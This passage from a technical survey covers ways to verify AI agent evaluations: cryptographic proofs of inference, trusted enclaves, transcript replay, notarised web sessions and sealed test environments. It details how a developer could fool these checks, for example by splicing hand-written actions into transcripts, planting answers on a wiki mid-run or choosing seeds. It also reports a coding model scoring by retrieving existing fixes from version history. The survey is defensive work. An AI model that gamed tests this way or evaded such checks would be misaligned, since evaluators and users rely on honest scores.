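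That rate counts the tokens the prover processes, but by default each proof checks only the token that follows the window. Proving a window takes about 9 seconds of GPU time, so checking a 200-token action this way would take half an hour. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but it applies a looser test than whether the model would have ranked the token first.

Three mathematicians founded the start-up Attestable in Israel in 2025, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. When it announced its funding in August 2026, it wrote that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* compares this claim with the company's technical post. The post reports 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with a context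 limit of about 16,000 tokens, and calls the figures "alpha results". Verification takes well under a second.

Attestable's post does not name the proof system or analyze its soundness, and as of 12 August nobody outside the company could repeat the measurements. In November, Xia and colleagues still cited only the company's blog for those measurements. Until the company publishes the design, anyone who accepts one of its proofs has to trust its cryptographers, even though the main reason to use a proof is to avoid that kind of trust.

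| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | One million tokens at that rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | CPU server | 2.5 | 4.6 days | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M | CPU server | 1.4 | 8.1 days | Gailly and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One GPU | 44 | 6.3 hours | Solberg |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 | 5.2 hours | noze |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 111 | 2.5 hours | Solberg |

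The times for a million tokens are too low for a single long run, because they assume that every token takes the same amount of work. A transformer compares each token with all earlier ones, so the work for this step, called attention, grows with the square of the sequence's length. In Sable, attention makes up about half of the work at 16,384 tokens. This extrapolates to about nine days and $520 for one unbroken sequence of a million tokens, instead of six hours and $16. A harness that keeps the context short would bring the time and cost down again, but would create more sequences to prove.

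### Proofs about an integer copy

A proof needs a computation with exactly one right result, and ordinary floating-point inference can give more than one. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove an integer version of the model, which rounds every intermediate value by fixed rules. The score is then the integer version's, and its outputs can differ from the original model's. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg found that the integer version and the original rank the same token first at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick disagrees with its original at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another.

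This matters less for an evaluation than for a commercial service, because the developer can run the whole test on the integer version. Readers then have to decide whether the model that customers use would do as well. On MMLU and the maths problems of GSM8K, two benchmarks of short tasks without tools, Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. In a long agent run, a single different token can lead to a different search and a different page, so a close match on MMLU is only weak evidence that their agent scores would match.

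Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. Evaluating 500 tasks with 40 windows each would require that many. Sable therefore suits open models, but an auditor with a GPU can download an open model and repeat its computation for about a fortieth of the cost of the proof. The proof mainly helps people who cannot run the model, because checking it takes less than a minute on one processor core. FlashProve hides the weights, and its protocol has a machine-checked proof of soundness and secrecy.

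### Proving only a sample of the computation

A prover can do less computation by proving only part of each pass. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide the model's computation into chunks, such as one part of a layer, and have the prover commit to all the values sent from one chunk to the next. After the prover has committed, a random draw decides which chunks it has to prove. Llama-2-70B had 163 chunks, and the prover handled five of them (the first, the last and three random ones) in 1,259 seconds.

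If the developer ran a different model, practically every chunk is wrong and any sample will reveal it. If only one of the 161 chunks in between is wrong, the sample includes it with probability 3/161, or 1.9 percent. Checking 20 random chunks instead of three raises this to only 12.4 percent. The random draw must also come from a source outside the prover's control. When Lim and Yong derived it from the prover's own commitments, a cheating prover could change its commitments and draw again every 12.5 milliseconds (measured on GPT-2) until it got a favourable sample.

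Song's design, FlashProve-Next, also samples operations, but avoids the integer copy. The provider serves its model in ordinary floating point and records the intermediate values. Each sampled operation must match a reference calculation to within the rounding error that the hardware allows. But with the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in every response, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Song chose these limits assuming that a dishonest provider wants to save money by running a cheaper model, and such a provider gains little from the leeway.

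A developer cheating on an evaluation has the real model and is willing to run it, but needs to change only the few tokens that decide the task. In the library example, that means one number. Lowering the limit to 10 percent requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, which makes the proof 6.6 times as much work, and still lets the developer change far more tokens than it needs to. These sampled proofs can show that the named model generated most of the tokens in a run, but not that it generated the ones that decided the task. As with spot checks of observations, it is safer to pick whole tasks at random and prove every step of them.

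### Running the agent in an enclave

The harness is the easiest part to put in an enclave. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw that runs in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and calls GPT-5.1 over the internet. The attestation covers the code that makes these calls, so a reader can see what the agent sends and where. The code can also check for the provider's genuine certificate, which rules out an impostor server. An outside evaluator could use this design to test a closed model without the developer's help, but readers would have to trust the provider about which model answered, because the attested code cannot establish which weights produced the reply.

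Responses took 25 to 38 percent longer than without the enclave, for example 2.8 seconds instead of 2.05. Producing an attestation added a tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as a typical machine that can run OpenClaw without an enclave, but still only 19 cents an hour. In this design, the hardware measures a public wrapper program, and the developer's private agent loads afterwards, unmeasured. If that agent can execute commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the wrapper. For an evaluation, the whole harness should instead load before the measurement, or the measured program should hash whatever loads later and include the hash in the signed statement.

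To cover the model as well, the enclave needs a GPU. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built such a system, called Omega, from an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. It runs many agents and their model inside one protected virtual machine, which the processor divides into privilege levels:

- **Level 0** holds a small monitor that starts the machine and sets up the other levels.
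- **Level 1** holds the orchestrator, which launches agents and checks each tool call against a policy. The log and the software that controls the GPU are also here.
- **Level 2** holds the agents and the model.

Code at one level cannot access the memory of a more privileged level. In an evaluation, the harness's record-keeping could run at level 1, where no program that the model writes and runs at level 2 could access its memory. The log links each output to its input, its context and the policy in force. Bodea and colleagues did not give each agent its own virtual machine because these took 18 seconds to start and the processor supports only about 500 of them.

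Measuring everything again for each agent would also be slow, because the model alone can be many gigabytes. Omega avoids this with what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. The hardware, GPU and runtime stay the same from one agent to the next, so Omega measures them once and reuses the result. Each new report covers only what changes, such as the agent's program. Omega gives each agent a single identity by combining the hashes of the components that influence it, including the model, any fine-tuned additions, the prompts and the tools. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, a checker could verify the platform once and then read 500 short reports.

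Omega does not defend against physical attacks or side channels, and it assumes that a component with the right hash will behave as expected. Remote services are outside the protected area.

The first double-blind evaluation used a model that fitted on one GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a machine with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs and encrypted links between them. Switching the protection on slowed a model with 229 billion parameters by about 1.5 percent on four GPUs and about 3 percent on eight, compared with runs on the same machine with it off. One such machine is enough for many large models. They did not test several machines joined together, which is a harder problem.

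With unmodified software, the loss was 30 to 40 percent. Each instruction that the processor sends to a protected GPU crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with 181 such instructions per step of text generation, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Recording the instructions once and letting the GPU repeat the whole sequence by itself reduced this to 1.04 times.

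This probably explains much of the contrast with *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), where Llama-3.1-8B on one H200 GPU lost 63 percent of its throughput with one request at a time and 35 percent with 64 at once. A small model finishes each step quickly, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the step's time. Agent evaluations may also lose more than 1 to 3 percent, since agents often read long pages and write short actions, and Asad and Grunseid found high losses when the input was long and the output short. Even a 60 percent loss would make a run 2.5 times as long, which is a small increase next to what a proof would add.

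Schambach and colleagues also point out that the administrator of Kubernetes, the software many companies use to manage their servers, can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine. This gap matters when a cloud team runs the evaluation. The researchers' system therefore measures the application as well as the machine, and releases decryption keys only to an application with the right hash.

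### Replaying the model's outputs

An auditor who has the weights can check a transcript without proofs or enclaves. Because of the causal mask, one pass over the recorded text gives the token the model would produce at every position, which the auditor compares with the recorded token. The auditor also takes the observations from the record and so does not need to contact any website. The check is usually much faster than the original run, in which the model produced its tokens one at a time.

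The same input does not always give the same output, which complicates the comparison. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the GPU is handling at the same time.

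The effect on the model's scores for the next token is usually tiny. But when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ. If the changed token is part of a search query, the agent also gets different pages. An auditor who let the model write freely from the same question could soon end up with a different run, even if the developer was honest. Replay limits this divergence by feeding in the recorded token at each position, whatever the auditor's copy would have chosen. A different choice then counts as one mismatch and does not affect the rest.

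Two methods from 2025 allow for these small differences. With TOPLOC, the developer stores a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values during the run, and the auditor recomputes the values and checks that they are close enough. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, or about 8 megabytes for a million. DiFR compares the tokens instead. Song groups it with methods that repeat the run from the same random seed. Models usually choose among likely tokens at random, and the seed fixes those choices, so an auditor with the same seed should get the same token almost everywhere.

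A fingerprint alone is not enough for agent evaluations. A developer with the real weights can write a clever action by hand, insert it into the transcript, run the model over the edited text and store the resulting fingerprint. The auditor's values will match because the model processed the same text. To determine whether the model would have generated the action, the auditor must also check the tokens.

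The token check should accept a mismatch only where the auditor's copy of the model scores the recorded token almost as highly as its own choice. The developer can then influence the run only where the model's top choices were nearly tied. A rule that allowed a fixed share of mismatches would be weaker. If the model wrote 20,000 tokens and rounding explains mismatches at 1 percent of them, allowing 1 percent would let the developer replace any 200 tokens, which is enough to change many decisive actions. The seed also needs protection, because a developer that picks it can try many and keep the one that gives the result it wants. Solberg's system derives the seed from a random number that the client supplies, and an evaluator could supply one in the same way.

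Integer models remove the need for a tolerance. Sable's integer version of a model gives the same result on any machine, so a replay has to match exactly, and a single mismatched token is evidence of cheating or a fault. The developer has to run the evaluation on that version, which is less accurate than the original model.

Song points out that TOPLOC and DiFR both require the auditor to have the weights, the full text and the seed. Developers of closed models will rarely agree to share these, but they could let the auditor's program do the replay in an enclave. The agent would first run on ordinary servers with full access to its tools. The transcript would then be a fixed file, so the procedure of Schnabl and colleagues for fixed prompts would apply with few changes. The transcript would replace the prompts, and the signed result would be the number and size of the mismatches. The enclave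 needs no connection to the web, so neither the weights nor the test questions can leak out.

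## Authenticating answers from websites and outside tools

An auditor who replays a run takes its web pages from the developer's record. To show that those pages came from the websites named in the record, the developer needs evidence from another party involved when the harness fetched them. This can be a notary that takes part in the encrypted connection, an enclave that fetches the page itself, or the website's operator. Their evidence establishes which bytes a server sent. An evaluator also has to ask whether another visitor would have received the same page and whether the developer helped write it.

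### Why a recorded web session proves nothing

Websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. When the harness connects, the server presents a certificate and signs its part of a key exchange, so the harness can verify that it has reached the right server. Both sides then use the same secret keys. Each message carries a short authentication tag, which the sender computes from the message and a key. The receiver repeats the computation to check that nobody altered the message on the way.

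The tag authenticates the message to the harness because only the server and the harness hold the key, and the harness did not write the message. An outsider cannot rule out that the harness wrote it. The developer controls the harness, so the developer can write a page stating that the library got its new roof in 1987, encrypt the page and compute a valid tag. The server's signature would not expose the forgery because it covers only the key exchange. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a record to a screenshot of a bank balance, which anyone could have edited. Cryptography applied afterwards cannot prove that the record is genuine, because that requires a witness to take part in the session while it is running.

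### Splitting the key with a notary

The client cannot forge a response if it gets the key for the tags only after committing to what it received. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) showed how to arrange this without changing the website. DECO splits the key, as does the open-source software TLSNotary. The result is a notarised TLS transcript, or *web proof*. In a simple version of DECO, with a notary as the witness, a session runs as follows.

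1. The server picks a secret number *s* and sends *S* = *s*·*G*, where *G* is a public point on an elliptic curve. Recovering *s* from *S* is infeasible. The notary picks a secret *n* and sends *N* = *n*·*G* to the harness. The harness picks a secret *h* and sends the server *h*·*G* + *N*, which looks like any other client's reply.
2. The server multiplies this reply by *s* and obtains *Z* = *s*(*h* + *n*)·*G*. The harness can compute *h*·*S* and the notary can compute *n*·*S*. These two parts add up to *Z*, but neither side knows the other's part.
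3. The session keys derive from *Z*. The harness and the notary work them out by two-party computation, a technique for evaluating a function of two secrets without revealing either. The harness receives the key for reading the messages, and each side receives half of the key for the tags.
4. Together they compute the tag for the request, and the harness sends the request to the server.
5. The harness passes the encrypted response to the notary and only then receives the notary's half of the key. It can now check the tags, but it can no longer swap the response for another.
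6. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, so that people who were absent can rely on it.

The notary never sees the page, but if it colludes with the developer, the two together hold the whole key and can fabricate any exchange. Outsiders therefore have to trust the notary not to collude. TLSNotary suggests accepting a result only when enough independent notaries have signed it. Each notary has to witness a separate session, so if the page changes often, the sessions may record different content. Grigor and colleagues hoped to split a single notary's role among several organisations, which TLSNotary still described as impractical in June 2026.

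In an evaluation, a simpler option is for the evaluator to act as the notary, since it knows when the run takes place and can keep a server online for it. The evaluator then doesn't have to trust anyone else for this link. Readers have to trust the evaluator, but they usually already trust it to choose the tasks.

DECO also lets the client reveal part of a response and hide the rest, so a dishonest client can present a genuine fragment out of context. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a bank customer sends customer service a message containing the text "balance: $5000", opens the list of pending messages, and reveals only that fragment, which the bank's server did send. Search engines usually repeat the query on the results page, so a developer could search for "new roof 1987" and reveal those words as if they were a result. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by having the client prove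 where the fragment appears in the page's structure. An evaluator can instead require the whole page.

### Notaries that forward the traffic

Two-party computation is slow, but a notary can avoid most of it by relaying messages between the harness and the website. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a design in which the harness holds all the keys and the notary keeps a copy of the encrypted messages it relays. The harness cannot substitute another response because the notary already has the one that arrived. Afterwards, the harness gives a zero-knowledge proof that its keys come from the handshake the notary recorded.

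This design adds the assumption that nobody can hijack the route between the notary and the website, because someone who did could redirect the connection to a fake server. The website also sees the notary's address instead of the developer's, and many sites block data-centre addresses.

*Proxying Is Enough*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, shows that the harness can also skip the proof about its keys for ordinary web pages, but not in general. With AES-GCM, one of the two main encryption schemes in TLS, a client can construct a single encrypted message that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys. A dishonest client could prepare such a message, edit its own record on the website so that the server sends exactly those bytes, and then show the notary the second key and the second text. The paper proves that ordinary web pages are safe from this attack because HTTP responses contain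 enough of what it calls variable padding. Dropping the proof cuts running time by 60 to 90 percent in common cases. A tool that uses TLS without HTTP, as some messaging services do, still needs the proof.

### Large pages and many connections

The choice between the two kinds of notary depends mostly on the developer's internet connection. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives times for a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte response. A session with a split key took 14.5 seconds over cable and 3.6 seconds over fibre, compared with 1.6 and 1.0 seconds with a forwarding notary. Split-key sessions are slower mainly because the client has to upload about 30 megabytes before one can begin. That takes 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second but about one second at a gigabit per second. At the faster speed, a split-key session lasts less than twice as long as a forwarded one. Developers usually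 run evaluations in data centres with fast connections, so they can often use the stronger split-key design.

Page size has little effect on the time required if the developer lets the notary see the whole page. The harness then sends the notary the key for the server's messages, with a proof that the key belongs to this session, and the notary decrypts the page itself. In TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), responses of 1 and 51 kilobytes took almost equally long. Hiding a single byte of the 51-kilobyte response added about three seconds. Public web pages contain nothing that needs hiding, but a notary that reads them may be able to guess a private test question.

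Outgoing data requires much more upload than incoming data. TLSNotary expected its 2025 upgrade to require about 25 megabytes of upload per split-key session, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte sent and 40 kilobytes for each kilobyte received. This suits fetching a web page, because the request is short and the page is long. It suits calling a language model through a provider's interface poorly, because the harness sends the whole conversation and gets back a short action.

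Web content is also harder to authenticate when an agent uses a full browser, because one page can load text, scripts and images from many servers, each over its own connection. If a page draws on 20 servers, split-key sessions for all of them would need about 600 megabytes of upload, which takes four minutes at 20 megabits per second. TLSNotary (2025) warned that slow sessions can fail because connections may time out before the notary has finished. If the agent sees a screenshot, the auditor needs evidence both that the files are authentic and that an unmodified browser turned them into that image.

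TLSNotary works only with TLS 1.2, so it cannot certify answers from a site that requires TLS 1.3. *TLSNotary*, the roadmap from its developer PSE, lists support for TLS 1.3 as paused and a production release as planned for the second half of 2026. The project has since announced a first beta. DECO's design covers both TLS 1.2 and 1.3.

### Enclave proxies

With an enclave proxy, the harness sends its request to an enclave, which fetches the page over its own TLS connection and signs the request and the response. Town Crier, an early system of this kind, supplied web data to programs on a blockchain. The website needs no changes, and the enclave has access to the plaintext.

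*TLS sessions from within TEEs*, by Brousseau, describes a system that the wallet company Turnkey built on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The enclaves have no network connection, so a program on the host machine opens the connection and relays the bytes. The enclave creates the session keys and checks the website's certificate itself. The host cannot read or alter the encrypted messages, and if it sends the traffic to the wrong server, the certificate check fails. The enclave then signs a statement that a given address returned certain content at a certain time.

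The host can still refuse to forward messages. The enclave can detect this, but the auditor can't unless the enclave also reports failed requests. Without those reports, a developer that hosts the proxy could block any page it expects to mislead the agent and present the run as if the agent had never tried to open it. An evaluator should therefore require a signed, numbered log of all attempted requests.

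Turnkey's enclaves rebuild their signing key at start-up from shares that people submit, so that the key survives a restart. Anyone who collected enough shares could rebuild it outside the enclave and sign invented pages. An enclave that generates its own key avoids this risk, but the auditor then has to check a new key after each restart.

The auditor must also check that the attestation comes from the machine that fetched the pages. *PRA-TLS* (2026) considers a relay attack, in which a malicious program forwards the attestation request to a genuine enclave elsewhere and presents the reply as its own. The attack fails if the signed report contains the public key used to check the pages, because the malicious program lacks the matching secret key.

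A developer should not run the proxy on its own premises. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls the physical security of enclaves brittle and notes that in 2025 someone built hardware to exploit its weaknesses. The evaluator, or a cloud company with no interest in the score, is a better host.

The payment service Peer recently replaced its notaries with enclaves and cut the time for checking a payment from about 30 seconds to less than one. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) criticises the change, though TLSNotary's developers say they are not neutral. They concede that forging a payment became harder, because Peer alone had held the old signing key and a forger would now have to subvert Amazon. But they object that customers' login credentials, which used to go only to the bank, now pass through the enclave in readable form. They also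 point out that the 30-second figure came from an older implementation.

The objection is weaker for an evaluation that reads public websites, because the agent usually has no login to protect. In a private test, however, the search queries themselves are sensitive. Running the notary inside an enclave addresses this. The notary still has access only to encrypted traffic, and a dishonest operator would have to break the enclave to sign an invented page. In measurements by Grigor and colleagues, a session of 32 messages took 152 seconds with the notary inside an enclave and 136 seconds with it outside one.

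### Signed answers and attested tool servers

A website could make all of this unnecessary by signing its responses. The signature has to cover the request and the time as well as the answer, or a developer could attach a genuine answer to a different question. Zhang and colleagues argue against relying on websites for this because changing servers is expensive and each operator could decide which data its users may prove to others. These objections are strongest for the open web. An evaluator that uses five commercial tools can ask five companies for signatures, or choose tools whose makers provide them.

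A signature identifies who sent an answer but does not show how the sender produced it. If the tool provider runs its server in an enclave, an attestation can also identify the program that produced the answer. The provider can then sign false answers only by loading a different program, which changes the measurement. *Verification of Lightning Network Channel Balances with Trusted Execution Environments (TEE)* (2025) applies this method to a Bitcoin payment network. An enclave attests a report on the funds in a payment channel, and a service delivers the report over an interface that a notary can certify. In a variant, the enclave signs the report directly, so no notary is needed.

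An operator can move an existing web server into an enclave without rewriting it. Flashbots' *attested-tls-proxy* runs in front of the server and handles the attestation, with a matching program on the client's side. This gives the client a channel to an attested server, but the client could still make up answers and claim the server sent them, just as with plain TLS. Evidence that convinces a third party requires the server to sign each answer or the harness to run in an enclave too.

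An attested tool server is the best of these options when the developer owns the tool, because the auditor can read the program and check that it doesn't treat test questions differently. The measurement must also cover the tool's data, or the developer could still plant a page in a search index.

| Method | Who must be honest | Who can read the page besides the harness | What the service must change |
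|---|---|---|---|
| Split-key notary | Notary, website | Nobody, unless the harness reveals it | Nothing |
| Forwarding notary | Notary, website, network between them | Nobody, unless the harness reveals it | Nothing, but it may block the notary's address |
| Enclave proxy | Chip maker, website | The enclave | Nothing, but it may block the proxy's address |
| Signed answers | Website | Nobody | Sign each answer |
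| Attested tool server | Chip maker, whoever supplies the data | Nobody | Run in an enclave, publish the code |

### Overhead in an agent's loop

Grigor and colleagues tested notaries and enclave proxies as ways to authenticate answers from commercial language models. An outside evaluator needs this authentication when it has no access to the weights. In their comparison of methods, a call through an enclave proxy takes about as long as a direct call, and a web proof takes two to five times as long. The paper's abstract gives the overhead of web proofs as typically under three times.

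Each test message had a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte response. The table gives the average time per message in seconds.

| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
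| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The notary adds roughly the same delay for every model, 0.6 to 1.1 seconds for the first message and 4.3 to 5.2 seconds for the 32nd. The delay grows because every call sends the whole conversation again. Fast models slow down most in relative terms, and by the 32nd message a notarised call takes 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as a direct one. These ratios for the 32nd message are somewhat too high, because they compare a long conversation with a direct call that contains one short message. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a notarised session of 32 messages took 136 seconds, against about 58 seconds for 32 short direct calls, which is 2.4 times as long and in line with the abstract.

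To get even this result, Grigor and colleagues had to open a new, slightly larger session for each message while the model was still answering the previous one. A single session for the whole conversation took 9.8 seconds to set up for six messages, the most the notary could handle. Opening a session for each message cut the set-up time to 1.5 seconds and made 32 messages possible.

The notaries that Grigor and colleagues ran themselves accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, and a public one accepted 4 kilobytes sent and 16 received. At 1.5 kilobytes per exchange, a conversation reaches 64 kilobytes after about 43 exchanges. An agent that reads web pages reaches the limit much sooner. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older parts of the conversation, but doing so in an evaluation may change the score.

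Their trading agent uses the enclave proxy only for public data. Calls to the model go through a notary because they contain an access key and possibly a private prompt. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average with the notary and 4.2 seconds when an enclave proxy handled the model calls instead. They considered the extra 1.6 seconds acceptable for trades made at intervals. There is more reason to use the proxy in an evaluation with hundreds of calls per task.

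### A search and two pages

Suppose the agent gets the library question again, and this time the evaluator acts as a notary for every web request.

1. The agent searches for "library roof". The harness sends the query to a search engine, hiding its access key from the notary and revealing everything else. The result, 20 kilobytes long, lists the council's minutes and a page on a local history wiki that anyone can edit.
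2. The agent opens the minutes, 45 kilobytes of badly scanned text, and finds nothing it can read.
3. The agent opens the wiki page, 30 kilobytes long, which gives the year as 1987. It answers "1987", and the grader awards a point.

On a fibre connection, the three sessions would take about 11 seconds with a split key and upload about 90 megabytes. They would take about 3 seconds with a forwarding notary. If the model ran behind a provider's interface, a notary like the one Grigor and colleagues used could not certify the next call to the model, because the conversation now contains 95 kilobytes of web text.

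The auditor first checks the signatures and confirms that each certificate belongs to the right website. It then matches each session to the transcript. In Grigor and colleagues' scheme, the agent's identity document contains the hashes of two small programs per tool, one that turns the model's action into a web request and one that extracts text from the response. The auditor runs both. The run fails if the request in step 1 contains a different query from the one the model wrote, or if the text the model read in step 3 is missing from the wiki's response. These checks prevent the developer from feeding the model a page that no website sent.

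The developer can still change the website. The harness receives the agent's search query before anyone else does, so the developer can pause the run at that point. An employee could then spend ten minutes finding the right answer, add it to the wiki page and let the run continue. The wiki's server would send the edited page, and the notary would correctly certify it. Keeping the question secret until the run begins does not prevent this. The evaluator can limit the time between the model's action and the matching request, since its own clock records when each session starts. It can also check the wiki's edit history for changes made during the run.

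### Authentic and representative answers

An observation is *authentic* if the named server sent those bytes in that session. It is *representative* if an ordinary user of the agent would have received much the same answer to the same request at about the same time. The methods above provide evidence only of authenticity. Luo and colleagues assume that the server is honest, and according to TLSNotary, trust in a proof also depends on confidence in the source.

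Websites adapt their answers to the visitor's account, location and language, without their operators intending to cheat. For example, one application that Zhang and colleagues built for DECO helps customers prove that a shop charged them a discriminatory price. A developer can exploit this variation by logging in to an account whose history pushes the useful page to the top of the search results. Hidden parts of a request can conceal such a login, so the evaluator should insist on seeing the whole request except a named access key, and should issue that key itself if possible.

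The method of certification can also affect what the agent sees. A website that blocks traffic from data centres may send an error page or a CAPTCHA to a forwarding notary or an enclave proxy, but send the article to a home user. The blocked response is authentic, but it may cause the agent to fail the task. Two developers whose agents reach the web through different proxies can therefore get different scores from equally good models. A split-key notary avoids this problem only if the harness connects from an address that the site accepts.

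An honest run can also be unrepresentative when the web contains the test's answers. If someone has posted a benchmark's questions and solutions on a forum, the agent may find them in a search. Every page is authentic, but the score measures how well the agent finds an answer key. The evaluator can search the fetched pages in the transcript for the wording of the questions and discard the affected tasks, though this would miss a paraphrased answer key.

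To test whether a page was representative, the evaluator can fetch it again soon afterwards from an unrelated address and without a login. A large difference suggests that the site personalised the page or that someone altered it briefly. Small differences, such as new advertisements, are normal, so the evaluator has to compare the passages that matter for the task. Comparing hashes would reject almost every live page. The second fetch will not reveal a planted sentence that is still there. To detect one, the evaluator needs a copy from before the developer could have known the question, which is one reason to run web tests on a frozen copy of the web.

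## Running the environment inside the measured boundary

An evaluator can rule out planted pages and personalised answers by keeping the agent away from outside services. If the files, programs and services that respond to the agent are all inside the enclave, every observation is the output of a measured program working on measured data. The attestation then covers the observations as well as the model's actions. This is fairly easy for a coding task in a single container and harder for a network of computers. The enclave can hold only a copy or imitation of the live web and human users.

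### What the measurement has to fix

Starting a virtual machine on protected hardware does not measure everything on its disk. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines, the launch measurement on AMD's chips typically includes only the virtual firmware, the first software to load. Measured direct boot adds the operating system's kernel and start-up settings to the measurement. To cover the remaining files, software can divide the disk into blocks, hash each block, hash those hashes in groups, and repeat until one root hash remains. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) uses this structure, a Merkle tree, on Intel's TDX. If the measured start-up settings contain the root hash, the machine detects a change to any file when it reads that file. AWS (2025) offers a ready-made alternative, a machine image with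 a measurement of all its contents.

An evaluation also loads tasks after the machine has started. TDX has four registers for such additions. When software records an item, the new value is

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ item),

where ‖ joins two strings. Software can add entries but cannot remove any. A harness can record the hash of each task's settings in this way before the task begins. If the developer later drops a failed task from the results, the register will not match the shorter list. The developer can still shut the machine down and start again, so someone outside the company still has to keep a log of attempts.

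| Item | What to record | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Software image | Hash of the operating system, tools and packages | A newer package already contains the solution |
| Starting files | Hash of every file, including the version history | The answer is among the files |
| Random seeds | The seed, which the evaluator picks and keeps secret until the run | The developer tries seeds until the task is easy |
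| Clock | The starting date, and the source of time for any time limit | Date-dependent programs fail, or the host stretches the limit |
| Processor and memory | The guaranteed amount, and the limit at which the system kills a program | Two developers run tests of different difficulty |
| Network rules | Every permitted connection, for every machine | The agent downloads the answer or reaches real systems |
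| Reset | The rule for rebuilding the environment, and its hash afterwards | Leftovers from one task affect the next |

A measurement taken at launch cannot include commands the agent issues later. *INTCC* (2026) describes this problem for analysts who work interactively on confidential data, since ordinary attestation assumes a fixed workload. The problem is easier to solve for an evaluation, because the agent's commands are outputs of a measured model and the harness records them in the transcript.

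### A software repair, step by step

Suppose an agent has to fix an open-source calendar package that miscounts the days in leap years. One enclave holds the model, the harness and a container, which is an isolated set of files and programs that shares the machine's kernel.

1. The evaluator builds an image with fixed versions of all the software. It adds the calendar package as it stood before the official repair, and deletes every later entry from the version history.
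2. The evaluator writes a settings file. It contains the hash of the image, the bug report, the hash of the hidden tests, a seed and a starting date. It allows two processor cores, 4 gigabytes of guaranteed memory with a kill limit of 12, and 200 actions, and it blocks all network connections. The evaluator publishes the file's hash before the developer learns anything about the task.
3. The enclave starts. The harness checks the image against the settings file, records the file's hash in a register and starts the container. It then tries to reach an outside address from inside the container and logs that the attempt failed.
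4. The agent runs the package's own tests, reads the error message, opens the source file and changes a line. Each observation follows from the starting files and the agent's own actions.
5. The harness stops the container, copies the changed source file into a fresh one and runs the hidden tests there.
6. The enclave signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the harness, the settings file and the transcript. The harness deletes both containers and builds the next task from its own image.

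The developer cannot invent an observation in this run without breaking the enclave, and the auditor has no websites or notaries to check.

Deleting the later version history in step 1 can change scores substantially. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. It found that in 63 percent of the successful repairs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, that model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Cursor reports the two changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. A score reported without its starting files and network rules could be off by 14 to 21 points.

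### How resource limits change scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The experiment kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied the resources over six settings, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommendations to no limit. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

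When the system killed containers as soon as they exceeded their recommended memory, the rate of infrastructure errors was 5.8 percent. Tripling the allowance cut the rate to 2.1 percent but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut the error rate by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the extra resources were now helping the agent solve tasks. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which crashes the run if there isn't enough memory. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs little memory, so the limit can determine which of two models does better.

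The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount and the kill limit for every task. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match. A signed settings file lets anyone check whether the configurations match.

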